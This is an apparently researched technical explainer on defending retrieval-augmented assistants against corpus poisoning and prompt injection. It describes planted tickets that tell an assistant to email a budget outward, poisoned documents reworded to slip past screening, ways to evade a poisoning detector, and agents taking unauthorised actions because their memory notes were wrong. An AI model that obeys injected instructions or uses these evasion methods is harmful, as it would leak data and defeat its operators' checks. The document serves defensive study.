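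Users should know when a limit has hidden results. When a Munin user restricts a search to part of the collection, the assistant reports how many results it found there and how many there are in the whole collection. Fischer and colleagues added this notice so that users wouldn't mistake the effect of a filter for a gap in the literature. The example company could similarly tell an employee that an answer draws on two of 14 relevant tickets.

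In a tiered system, the count should cover only documents the reader may open. Munin doesn't need this restriction because everyone in its reference deployment shares one collection.

### Lowering their rank

A system can also add trust to the search score. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rank each document by

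score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity,

where trust and similarity both run from 0 to 1, and α sets how much trust counts. Suppose a false ticket has a similarity of 0.95 and a trust of 0.2, and the genuine staff document has 0.80 and 0.9. The ticket leads by 0.15 on similarity and trails by 0.70 on trust, so it ranks first whenever α is below 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18.

| α | False ticket (similarity 0.95, trust 0.2) | Genuine staff document (0.80, 0.9) | Irrelevant staff document (0, 0.9) |
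|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

In the bottom row, even a staff document with no relevance to the question outranks the ticket. An honest ticket with the same trust and similarity would get the same score, so a customer's accurate report of a gas leak could rank below a staff document such as the canteen rota. A ticket whose trust is 0.7 lower than another document's outranks it only if the ticket's similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × α / (1 − α). At an α of 0.6, that is 1.05, which is more than the full range of similarity scores.

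Karunanidhi found both problems in Aegis, an open-source agent memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges containing a false answer, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when she had 20. The exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

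Aegis adds trust to similarity in the same way, along with three smaller terms. Without those terms, its default weights correspond to an α of 0.20, so false text ranks above true text if its similarity score is more than 0.175 higher. The false text scored 0.32 higher, and correct answers rose only to 32%, an increase that could be due to chance. Raising the trust weight to the equivalent of an α of 0.44 increased correct answers to 47.5%.

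Karunanidhi then gave the low trust label to the memories that contained the true answers, and planted nothing. The higher weight cut correct answers from 86% to 4%, because none of those memories reached the model. The agent declined to answer in 96% of cases, which is better than inventing an answer. Karunanidhi calculates that a system that gets 10% of its evidence from distrusted writers would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

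The higher weight also stopped the attack less effectively than it stopped honest evidence, because attackers, unlike most honest outsiders, write their text to match the question. In the first test, false text still made up 8.8% of what the agent retrieved.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight is usable in a system like this and recommends a cap, but hasn't built one. The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which covers only two weights. A weight between them might work in a collection where few trusted texts resemble the question. The case for a cap as a defence also still rests on arithmetic.

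Applying a weight to the relevance scores of unvetted documents doesn't limit how many of them an attacker can get into the prompt. If the prompt has places for five documents and one false support ticket scores high enough to be included, four more like it will fill the other places. A small change in the weight can exclude all five, but it also excludes every honest ticket. A cap of two unvetted documents limits the attacker to two places and never excludes customers' tickets entirely.

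### Estimating trust from ratings

Li and Chen don't assign trust by writer. Their system, TrustPropRAG, estimates it for each document from users' ratings and from links between documents. One kind of link joins documents that come from the same source or support each other. Another joins documents that contradict each other, and a small language model finds these contradictions by comparing texts. The system then chooses trust scores τ that make the following sum as small as possible:

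Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting pairs + Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting pairs + Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over rated documents.

Here w is the system's confidence in a link, and y is 0.9 for a document that users rated reliable and 0.1 for one they rated unreliable. Documents that support each other end up with similar scores, while the scores of documents that contradict each other diverge, so a rating also affects documents that nobody has rated. The effect weakens with each further link.

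The researchers took 300 questions from each of three public question sets and added false documents for half of them. They simulated ratings for 30% of the documents and set α at 0.6. Correct answers rose from 40% with ordinary retrieval to 60%, averaged over the three sets and three search methods. The share of genuine documents in the top five results rose from 38–57% to 77–96%.

An α of 0.6 is higher than the weight that ruined Aegis's answers, but the trust scores meant something different. Li and Chen's simulated ratings depended on whether a document was true, so their test included hardly any honest documents with low trust. Labels based on who wrote a document will give many honest documents low trust.

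Part of the gain also came from an easy test. Two of the question sets didn't record sources, so the researchers invented source groups and put true and false documents in separate ones. A bad rating for one false document then counted against the others in its group. On those two sets, with GPT-4o-mini, ordinary retrieval got 31% right, the full system got 49%, and the full system without the invented groups got 44%. On 100 questions about real web pages that disagreed, the full system got 59% right and the best alternative got 56%.

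Attackers could probably manipulate the ratings. The ratings still helped when Li and Chen flipped up to 40% of the labels at random, but an attacker would concentrate his ratings where they matter instead of spreading errors across true and false documents alike. Suppose a false document and a genuine one contradict each other and have no other links. A single "reliable" rating for the false one gives it a trust of 0.9 and the genuine one 0.1, because those values bring the whole sum to zero. With the similarities from the table and an α of 0.6, the false document then scores 0.92 and the genuine one 0.38.

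More links and ratings would dilute the effect, but a new document has few of either, so the same formula can hold back new information. If staff rated last year's price list reliable, this year's list contradicts a trusted document and starts with low trust until somebody rates it. A company that uses ratings should count only those from people whose judgment on the subject it would accept, and it should let a document's owner mark an old version as replaced.

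### Showing them with a warning

The most lenient option is to leave the ranking alone and tell the model where each document came from. Li and Chen tested a version of this by marking every document in the prompt as high, medium or low trust and telling the model to discount the low ones. On one question set with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised correct answers from 28% to 35%. Re-ranking without the marks gave 41%, and both together gave 46%. The marks helped only when the system had optimised the trust scores behind them. With scores it hadn't yet optimised, correct answers were at 27%.

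Honest users lose no search results, but an attacker can still fill every place with planted documents, so that the model receives no true one. Planted text may also cause the model to drop the warning, as Eve's report caused Copilot to leave out its citation. The application should therefore print the warning itself, using the labels of the retrieved chunks. The finance director would then see that an answer about a refund is based on five tickets from one customer, whatever the model wrote.

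The warning leaves the final judgment to her, which works for a decision as rare and important as a refund. It would probably work less well for support staff, who would see it on almost every answer and might stop reading it.

### Answering from each document separately

When the model reads all the passages together, one passage can change how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. A passage that contains an instruction to ignore other documents can then spoil only the answer based on that passage. According to Mohanty and colleagues, this makes it possible to prove how many corrupted passages the system can tolerate.

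The proof needs the corrupted passages to be a minority. With simple voting, the genuine passages that each state the answer must outnumber the false ones. Suppose the director asks what refund the company promised, and the system retrieves two false tickets that give the refund as "all of it" and three staff documents that give it as "half". The correct answer wins three votes to two. If only one of the staff documents mentions the refund, the tickets win two votes to one.

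Many attacks break this condition, as PoisonedRAG did by filling nearly all the places in the prompt. A cap on unvetted documents can make the poisoned ones a minority again if the labels are right, but it can't supply three staff documents that mention the refund. The system could instead count vetted documents first, use tickets only when the vetted documents don't address the question, and present the result as a customer's claim.

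Honest users no longer get answers that depend on combining several documents. If one document gives the date of a sale and another gives the time limit for refunds, neither alone shows whether the customer can still get a refund. The method also needs a separate model call for every passage.

As Li and Chen describe it, ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., 2025) looks for contradictions among the retrieved documents, keeps the largest group that has none, and builds the answer from keywords. False documents written for one purpose usually agree with each other, so the largest consistent group may be the attacker's. In Li and Chen's tests, ReliabilityRAG got 53% right on average, compared with 40% for ordinary retrieval and 60% for their own system, which, unlike ReliabilityRAG, also used the ratings.

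TriShieldRAG, from 2026, shows that voting among models can fail when they all read the same documents. Its last layer asks models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta the same question and accepts an answer if two of the three agree, but false evidence in the shared documents can mislead all three. In one test, agreement among the models reached 0.96 out of 1 while attacks succeeded almost 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the documents, as RobustRAG does, provides the independence that using different companies' models doesn't.

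Its middle layer has a similar weakness. It scores each document on source, relevance, and how many words it shares with the other retrieved documents. False texts about the same claim share many words, so they look consistent once there are enough of them. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to happen when false documents passed 50% of the results, but they measured thresholds of 21%, 25% and 56% on three collections. When five documents are retrieved, a single false one makes up 20% of the results, which is just below the thresholds for two of the collections.

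### Screening documents before indexing

TriShieldRAG's first layer tries to stop false documents before they enter the index by scoring each new document for suspicious features. A document that repeats the target question word for word gets 0.5 points, which is enough for the system to reject it. The three layers together cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% against the original PoisonedRAG texts, which begin with the question.

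Mohanty and colleagues then left the question out and gave each document a plausible title, without changing the false claims. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer, and the other two layers didn't compensate. On one collection, attacks succeeded 62% of the time with the full system and 56% with no defence. On another, the rates were 85% and 86%.

The middle layer failed even though the researchers had tagged every planted document as coming from a poisoned source, which gave the other documents a 0.18 advantage in trust score. A real company wouldn't have that tag. The layer also re-ranks only the documents the search has already picked, so it can't bring back genuine ones that false documents pushed out. Mohanty and colleagues suggest using information about sources in the search itself.

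Better detectors are unlikely to catch plain falsehoods. The screening in Karunanidhi's system caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one test set and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious words, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. The sentence about 15 playlists contains nothing suspicious, and a program would need the correct number to detect the error.

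Stricter screening also removes good documents. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* varied the threshold of one admission rule and found no setting that worked across collections. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, thresholds that kept out most of the poisoned documents also seriously degraded ordinary searches.

The tests in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) cover only retrieval, so they don't measure how many answers either effect would change.

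### How far the case against screening holds

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, make the stronger claim that an attacker can defeat every filter that works at indexing time. They start with a filter that rejects a new document if it would rank highly for too many of a set of sample questions. Their attacker writes ten documents that all match the same question and no others. The filter accepts all ten, and they take all ten places in the results for that question. In a full test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the answer repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of the targeted questions.

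A filter could look at uploads in groups, but a group of false documents on one narrow subject may resemble an honest upload on a narrow subject. Pathak and Sharma express this as

share of attacks caught − share of honest uploads flagged ≤ TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much honest uploads and attacks differ in the data available to the filter. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV were 0.03, a filter that flagged 1% of honest uploads could catch at most 4% of attacks.

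The inequality holds for any two kinds of data, so the argument depends on whether TV is close to zero. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell attacks from honest uploads. It separated them perfectly when the honest uploads were natural, including some on niche subjects. It did no better than guessing when the honest uploads were real groups of documents whose vectors the researchers had moved to the kind of position an attack would occupy. When such groups were among the honest uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks while flagging 1% of honest uploads overall.

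The result therefore depends on how often honest uploads land in those positions, which the experiment doesn't establish. If they rarely do, a company could catch most of these attacks while wrongly flagging few documents. The classifier's failure also doesn't prove that TV is near zero, because a better classifier might find a difference this one missed.

The proof is also narrower than the claim. It covers filters that use only the documents' vectors and the sample questions, not filters that read the text or check who wrote it. Reading the text doesn't help much against plain falsehoods, as Karunanidhi's test showed. Checking the writer can help, and Pathak and Sharma accept that their limit doesn't apply to it. An integrity label assigned at indexing time is one such check. The argument is a good reason not to rely on vectors alone, but it doesn't show that screening by source is useless.

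Pathak and Sharma also built a detector that runs after indexing and looks for new documents that fill the results for one question but rarely appear for any other. It caught all 300 attacks in their test while flagging 1% of honest cases. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to evade it by adding documents slowly, targeting popular questions, or asking fake questions to make the documents seem wanted. The detector also suits some collections better than others. In the example company, perhaps only one person will ever ask about a particular customer's refund, so honest tickets about that refund would look much like an attack.

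## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts

A cap on customers' tickets still lets at least one into the prompt, and one is enough to give the assistant a harmful instruction. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, or build the system so that a model that obeys them can do little damage. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue for the second approach. They propose that once an assistant has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

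### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to prioritize instructions from more privileged sources. A command in a customer's ticket would then rank below the finance director's question. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) identifies the principle behind this training as keeping instructions separate from data, as ordinary computer security does.

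This approach needs no labels or rules, and the assistant can still attempt any kind of task. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna still sometimes followed planted instructions.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks isn't good enough in security, because attackers look for the 1% that work. If each hostile ticket had an independent 1% chance of success, a customer who filed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Training a model to resist injections is a useful extra layer, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone when deciding whether to let an assistant send money or files.

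### A planner that never receives the ticket

Privilege separation, which Provos and colleagues used to protect a login program, also works for assistants. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model, the planner, has the tools and never receives that text.

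Suppose the finance director asks the assistant to open a refund case if ticket 4471 requests one. In the ticket, a customer claims that a salesman promised him £4,800. He has also added an instruction for any assistant reading it to email the draft budget to an outside address. The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The planner receives only the director's request. It asks the quarantined model to fill in a form with three fields: whether the customer wants a refund (yes or no), the order number (eight digits) and the amount (a number).
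2. The quarantined model reads the ticket. It may try to obey the planted instruction, but it can't send email or open the budget.
3. An ordinary program checks the form and rejects anything that doesn't fit the three fields.
4. The planner receives "yes", the order number and 4,800, and opens the case.

The customer still controls the three values. He can claim £4,800 for an order that cost £2,400, so the company should check the amount against its sales records before paying. But he can't use a refund case to make the system send an email, because his instruction never reaches the model that can send one.

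A form is too narrow if the director wants a summary of the complaint. In Willison's design, the quarantined model can write the summary, and an ordinary program stores it under a name such as "$summary". The planner can then have the program display $summary without receiving the text.

When a question covers many documents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a separate quarantined call for each document. If an engineer asks how many of 200 tickets report a faulty valve, each call reads one ticket and returns yes or no. A program then counts the yes answers, so a hostile ticket can change the total by at most one.

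The separation has to cover every model in the system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how an instruction planted in a database can spread from one agent to another in multi-agent systems. If the quarantined model's free-text summary goes to a second agent that can send email, the customer's instruction may reach that agent.

Some tasks don't fit this design. If the director asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planner can't choose the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation. *Twin Agent* (2026) similarly notes that a plan fixed entirely in advance can't use information that emerges only during the work, unless the system allows some feedback or replanning.

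### CaMeL and the wrong email address

Keeping the ticket away from the planner stops an attacker from changing which actions it chooses, but the attacker can still change the values those actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in 2025 with an example that Willison recounts. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner produces the right steps, which are to find the address and send the document. But if an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the planned steps and sends the document to the attacker.

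Their system, CaMeL, adds a check on where each value came from. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values it derived from which others. Because the address came from the notes, which are untrusted, CaMeL treats it as untrusted too. A rule for the email tool can then allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for any others.

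The protection depends on the interpreter and the rules, so neither model has to recognise an attack. Willison also sees a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the company hosting the planner would never receive the private documents.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL was much more secure than three lighter defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30% on the same benchmark.

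CaMeL's use of restricted Python makes planning easier, because models already write Python well. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the restricted version keeps features that make it hard to prove where information can go, such as errors that can send the program down a different path. It recommends a small language designed for security, with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### Following labels from the search to the email

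CaMeL's record of where values came from is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where that data, and anything computed from it, can go. For retrieved text, the system can start with each chunk's existing sensitivity and integrity labels.

Suppose the finance director asks, "What refund did we promise this customer? Write to him with our decision." The search retrieves three chunks, and the prompt containing them inherits their labels, as a summary would.

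| Text in the prompt | Who may read it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Everyone | Staff |
| Salesman's internal note | Staff and finance | Staff |
| Customer's ticket | Staff and finance | Customer |
| Whole prompt | Staff and finance | Treated as customer-written |

The assistant now drafts a letter and asks to email it. Before running the email tool, an ordinary program checks the labels. In the rules that Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool that sends data out may run if

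the prompt that led to the call is trusted, or

every recipient may read the data being sent.

The first condition fails because the ticket has lowered the prompt's integrity to that of a customer. The second fails because the customer isn't allowed to read the salesman's note, and the letter might reveal what the note says. The system therefore refuses to send the email unless the director approves it. It would also refuse to send the budget to an attacker's address, however the attacker worded the ticket. But it would let the assistant email the same letter to a colleague in finance who is allowed to read everything in the prompt.

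Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that checking recipients limits who can receive an email's contents but doesn't stop a ticket from causing the email. Checking trust stops the ticket from causing the email, but allows secrets to be sent to outsiders when the prompt is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. A company that worries about the model's own mistakes can require both checks.

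An answer on the screen can disclose information too. *SPA* (2026) treats the display as another destination and checks each item's labels before showing it. This is useful when several people share a conversation. A company also needs to control images in answers, which EchoLeak used to leak data.

### How often cautious labels get in the way

Tickets make up 5% of the chunks that the finance director can search. If the system retrieves ten chunks for each question, and each has an independent 5% chance of being a ticket, the share of prompts with at least one ticket is

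1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

So 40% of her prompts fall to customer integrity, and for those the assistant needs her approval to send an outside email, even if none of the tickets is malicious. With twenty chunks per question, the share rises to 64%. If she asks four questions in one conversation, with ten chunks each, the conversation has an 87% chance of being downgraded by the end.

In practice, tickets cluster, so a question about complaints may retrieve ten and a question about tax none. If tickets always arrived five at a time, the same overall 5% would affect only 10% of prompts. The company should measure the share of prompts affected on its own questions, especially those that people ask before sending something.

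This accumulation is called label creep. *APPA* (2026) limits it by keeping a separate label for each line of work, so a subtask can read a ticket without downgrading the rest of the job.

Systems combine every label in the prompt because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced a model's answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open problem.

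### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Often the ticket has no effect on the answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to keep the higher label in these cases. The model first answers from all the chunks. The system then tests whether the same answer would be almost as likely without the tickets. It measures this by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. The tickets are dispensable if

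perplexity without the tickets − perplexity with them ≤ λ,

where λ is the largest difference the company will accept. If the perplexity is 1.5 with all the chunks and 1.6 with only staff documents, the difference is 0.1. With λ at 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used in one experiment, the tickets don't matter enough to keep. The system then discards the first answer, runs the model again on the staff documents alone, and gives the new answer a staff label.

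The second run makes the method safe because the new answer can't repeat an instruction from a ticket the model didn't receive, even if the test is wrong or an attacker fools it. If the system instead kept the first answer to save time and only raised its label, a hostile ticket could influence an answer the system treats as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues built 3,465 questions on pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, and a better label was possible for 647 of them. With a small Llama 2 model, the method found the better label for 57% of these. But in 23% of the cases where it raised a label, it had overlooked an article that the original answer needed. A system that kept the original answers would have given all of those answers labels that were too high.

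In a smaller test with 40 conversations between a user and an assistant, a better label was possible in 20. The method found it in 17 with the small model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the models which documents had mattered worked in only 9 with the small model and 16 with the larger one. That approach is also easier to attack, since a hostile ticket could include an instruction to leave that ticket off the list.

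Even with the second run, the staff label can promise too much:

- If an employee has pasted the ticket into a wiki page with a staff label, the customer's text is still in the second prompt.
- False tickets may have taken places in the first search that genuine documents would have filled. The second answer then rests on whatever staff documents remain, unless the system searches again.

An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from raising the label, so honest users lose the benefit. The method also requires extra model calls. With two integrity levels, it needs only one comparison and one new answer, but when many labels don't fit into a single ranking, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

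If the director knows beforehand that she wants to send an email, the system can skip these steps and search only staff-written documents. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend their method for cases where nobody yet knows how the answer will be used.

### FIDES and the price of a guarantee

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to keep the label on the planner's prompt high by leaving out untrusted text until the planner needs it. When a tool returns data, FIDES hides only the parts that would lower that label. For a ticket, the planner could still receive the date and case number, which the ticketing system generated, while the customer's message stayed in a named variable.

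The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also open the variable, which CaMeL doesn't allow, but doing so lowers the prompt's label. Opening the variable lets FIDES attempt tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains.

FIDES can also consider how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice from eight departments carries three, which is too little to contain a planted instruction. A company could therefore let the planner act on a "yes" from a ticket but not on free text. The customer could still influence the decision by making the quarantined model answer "yes" when it should answer "no".

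Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The table compares it with an ordinary assistant and with the same assistant given labels and checks but no hidden variables.

| Design | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
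| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than labels and checks alone. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES will care more about the large drop in completed tasks compared with an unprotected assistant. Averaged over the four areas, the unprotected assistant completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%.

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and better models should reduce it. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. FIDES with o1 also scored an average of 16 points higher than a system with only labels and checks. With the checks switched off, its task completion rate was only 6.3 points lower than that of an ordinary assistant running on o1.

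A better model can't complete the remaining tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks by design because it can't tell a genuine bill from a forged one.

The zeros in the last column depend on FIDES's checks. With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text isn't enough if the planner can open it freely. With the checks on, the zeros follow almost directly from the labels, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A company has no such list of future attacks, and a single customer email mislabeled as coming from staff would get past the checks.

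### Secrets that leak through the choice of action

Suppose the director asks her assistant to send partners one of two standard letters, depending on whether next year's budget goes up or down. Neither letter contains anything from the budget, so both are labeled public and pass the check. But partners who know about the two letters can tell from the one they receive whether the budget is going up or down.

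Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of actions or from response times. They considered a stronger property, non-interference, which would cover those choices, but found it too restrictive because it would essentially ban the assistant from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

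*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds the same weakness in designs that tag values, such as CaMeL, and concludes that tags following only the data aren't enough for every plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that these leaks can be efficient. Each choice between two letters reveals one bit, so twenty choices could distinguish about a million possible salaries.

*SPA* closes the gap by checking the whole plan before running it. An action that depends on a condition inherits the labels of the data in that condition. Both letters would therefore count as derived from the draft budget, and the system would refuse to send them to partners. This also protects integrity, because an action that depends on a ticket's "yes" would count as customer-influenced. The drawback is that the system refuses more actions, including sending letters that the director intended to send.

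A company probably doesn't need this stricter rule for most of its assistants, since an attacker would have to control the plan or know it well. The rule matters more when an assistant runs many automated steps whose results outsiders can see.

### Who writes the rules and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison considers this a serious drawback because he still finds such policies hard to get right after two decades of working on application security.

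Kolluri and colleagues reply that the two general rules, on trusted prompts and permitted recipients, are enough for most practical purposes. The labels can often come from existing records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests using contact lists and access-control lists, and a company with tiered retrieval has already labelled its documents.

*APPA* lets an assistant use new tools that have no labels, but tracks every source whose label is unknown. An approved classifier can later assign a label, up to a limit the company set in advance, so that a classifier error can't turn untrusted text into trusted text. The guarantee then depends on the classifier never assigning a label that is too permissive.

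The other common complaint is about approvals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If the director has to approve an email for 40% of her prompts, she may soon approve everything without reading it.

Kolluri and colleagues respond that the usual comparison is unfair. Researchers count the tasks a protected assistant completes without approvals, then compare that number with the count for an unprotected assistant, which in practice would need a person to approve every important action. They propose counting approvals too. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because actions that passed the checks no longer needed a person's approval.

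Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the model the labels and rules so it can plan around them. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia, and Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once, and the assistant does all ten.

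This saves effort but makes safety depend more on a single decision. Someone who approves an email has to notice any instruction hidden in it, while someone who approves each action can see when one would send a file to a stranger. Kolluri and colleagues measured only harmless tasks and assumed that the user would approve every request, so their results don't show whether people would catch an attack. For text from customers, the director should probably keep approving each payment and outgoing email.

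*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a way to avoid some approvals. Assistants sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation, and a digital signature from a known maintainer could justify giving it a higher trust label. That would help with a supplier's installation guide, but not with a ticket from an unvetted customer.

### Believing a false answer

All these designs can block actions and disclosures, but the user may still believe a false answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The planner makes the right tool calls and every check passes, but the user still receives the empty summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that a planted calendar entry can change the text of an email even when the assistant can send it only to the right person.

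The published success rates leave these cases out. When Costa and colleagues counted attacks on FIDES, they excluded those that only altered text, without changing the assistant's actions or revealing a secret. This is reasonable for a test of tool use, but an assistant could still give false answers when the count of successful attacks is zero.

For the finance director, the excluded cases may matter most. If she asks what the company promised a customer, the quarantined model can accurately summarise the customer's false ticket, and the display check will pass because she is allowed to read it. If she then approves the refund herself in the payment system, the assistant has taken no action that a rule could block. Excluding tickets or marking them with a warning can help, but if she sees the claim, she still has to check it against the salesman's written offer.

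## Testing and monitoring a tiered system

A company can test a tiered system with test accounts, invented documents and a record of the chunks that reach the model. It should run the tests before launch and after any change to the index, the permissions or the model.

### Planting a document in every class

The plan starts with a table of who should be able to read what. For the example company, with the vetted security researcher as a fifth kind of reader, the table is:

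| Reader | Public | Partner | Staff | Finance | Vulnerability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Partner | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finance director | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vetted researcher | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Thirteen of the 25 cells are forbidden. The company should fill in the table from its policy, not from the system's current settings. Otherwise the finance folder that somebody shared with all staff would count as permitted, and the test would not catch the mistake.

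The company then plants a document in each class, containing a fact that couldn't come from anywhere else. For example, all five documents could give different discounts for an invented product, the Tamarisk valve. If the discount is 11% in the public document and 31% in the finance document, a customer who is told 31% has received finance material.

The planted documents should enter through the ordinary source systems, such as SharePoint, so that the test also covers how permissions are copied. A class spread over several places needs a planted document in each, as in the test for the Copilot fault. After launch, the planted documents can stay in the index to trigger an alarm whenever one enters the prompt of a reader who isn't allowed to see it.

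### Querying the forbidden cells

A tester should first search for each document using an account that is allowed to read it. If the finance director can't find the finance document, a customer's failure to find it doesn't show that the access controls work. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, describes an experiment with this problem. The attack recovered almost nothing from clinical notes even without a defence, so its failure against the defended system showed only that the attack was weak.

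The tester then tries every forbidden cell through each route by which text can reach a reader:

- **Search.** The tester asks about the planted fact directly, in other words, and without the invented name. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74% when questions left out the project's name.
- **Graph links.** A permitted document and a forbidden one mention the same invented supplier, which creates the two-step path behind every leak in Thornton's tests.
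- **Caches.** A permitted reader asks a question, and a restricted reader then asks it in nearly the same words.
- **Memory.** A permitted reader discusses the document with the assistant, and a restricted reader later asks the assistant about the same subject.

Agents may also store notes about who has authorised what, and these notes need their own tests. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that keeps a note only if it cites a message from someone entitled to give permission. With the filter in place, 149 of 2,772 unauthorised requests (5.4%) still appeared authorised in memory, because a note can cite the right person but misstate what they allowed or omit that they withdrew permission. In 30 of these cases, agents that relied on the notes took 58 of 60 unauthorised actions, while agents with accurate notes took none.

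The leak rate is the share of probes that put at least one forbidden chunk in the model's prompt. The company should report it separately for each cell and route, because an average over all of them can hide a cache that leaks every time.

### Why the answer alone is not enough

A forbidden chunk can enter the prompt without showing up in the answer, perhaps because the model relied on another chunk or declined to repeat it. A test that checks only the answer would pass, even though the next question might expose the chunk.

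Answers can also look safe because the search failed. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with memory, includes 73 questions from people who shouldn't receive the owner's private facts. One keyword-search system left the session containing the fact out of its top ten results for 76.7% of these questions. *MemArena* attributes the apparent privacy to missing information, since none of the systems it tested applied permissions. Such a system would probably leak more with a better search engine.

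Checking the prompt is also faster, because a program can compare chunk identifiers with the table without waiting for the model to write anything. But it misses some leaks, such as when a shared cache returns an answer without prompting the model, or when the model repeats something it learned in training. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes how attackers can learn about hidden data in databases that filter results after running a query, either from response times or from the filtered response itself. Counting returned chunks wouldn't reveal either attack.

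When testers score answers, they should look for the planted fact rather than copied wording. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removes any run of eight words matching a protected source. The guard eliminated copying of 20-token passages. However, an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

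### Recall for permitted readers

The company also has to measure recall, because a system that returns nothing has a leak rate of zero. This requires test questions for which a person has listed the relevant chunks that each reader is allowed to see. The tester should average recall separately for each level, because post-filtering can greatly reduce recall for customers without affecting it for the finance director.

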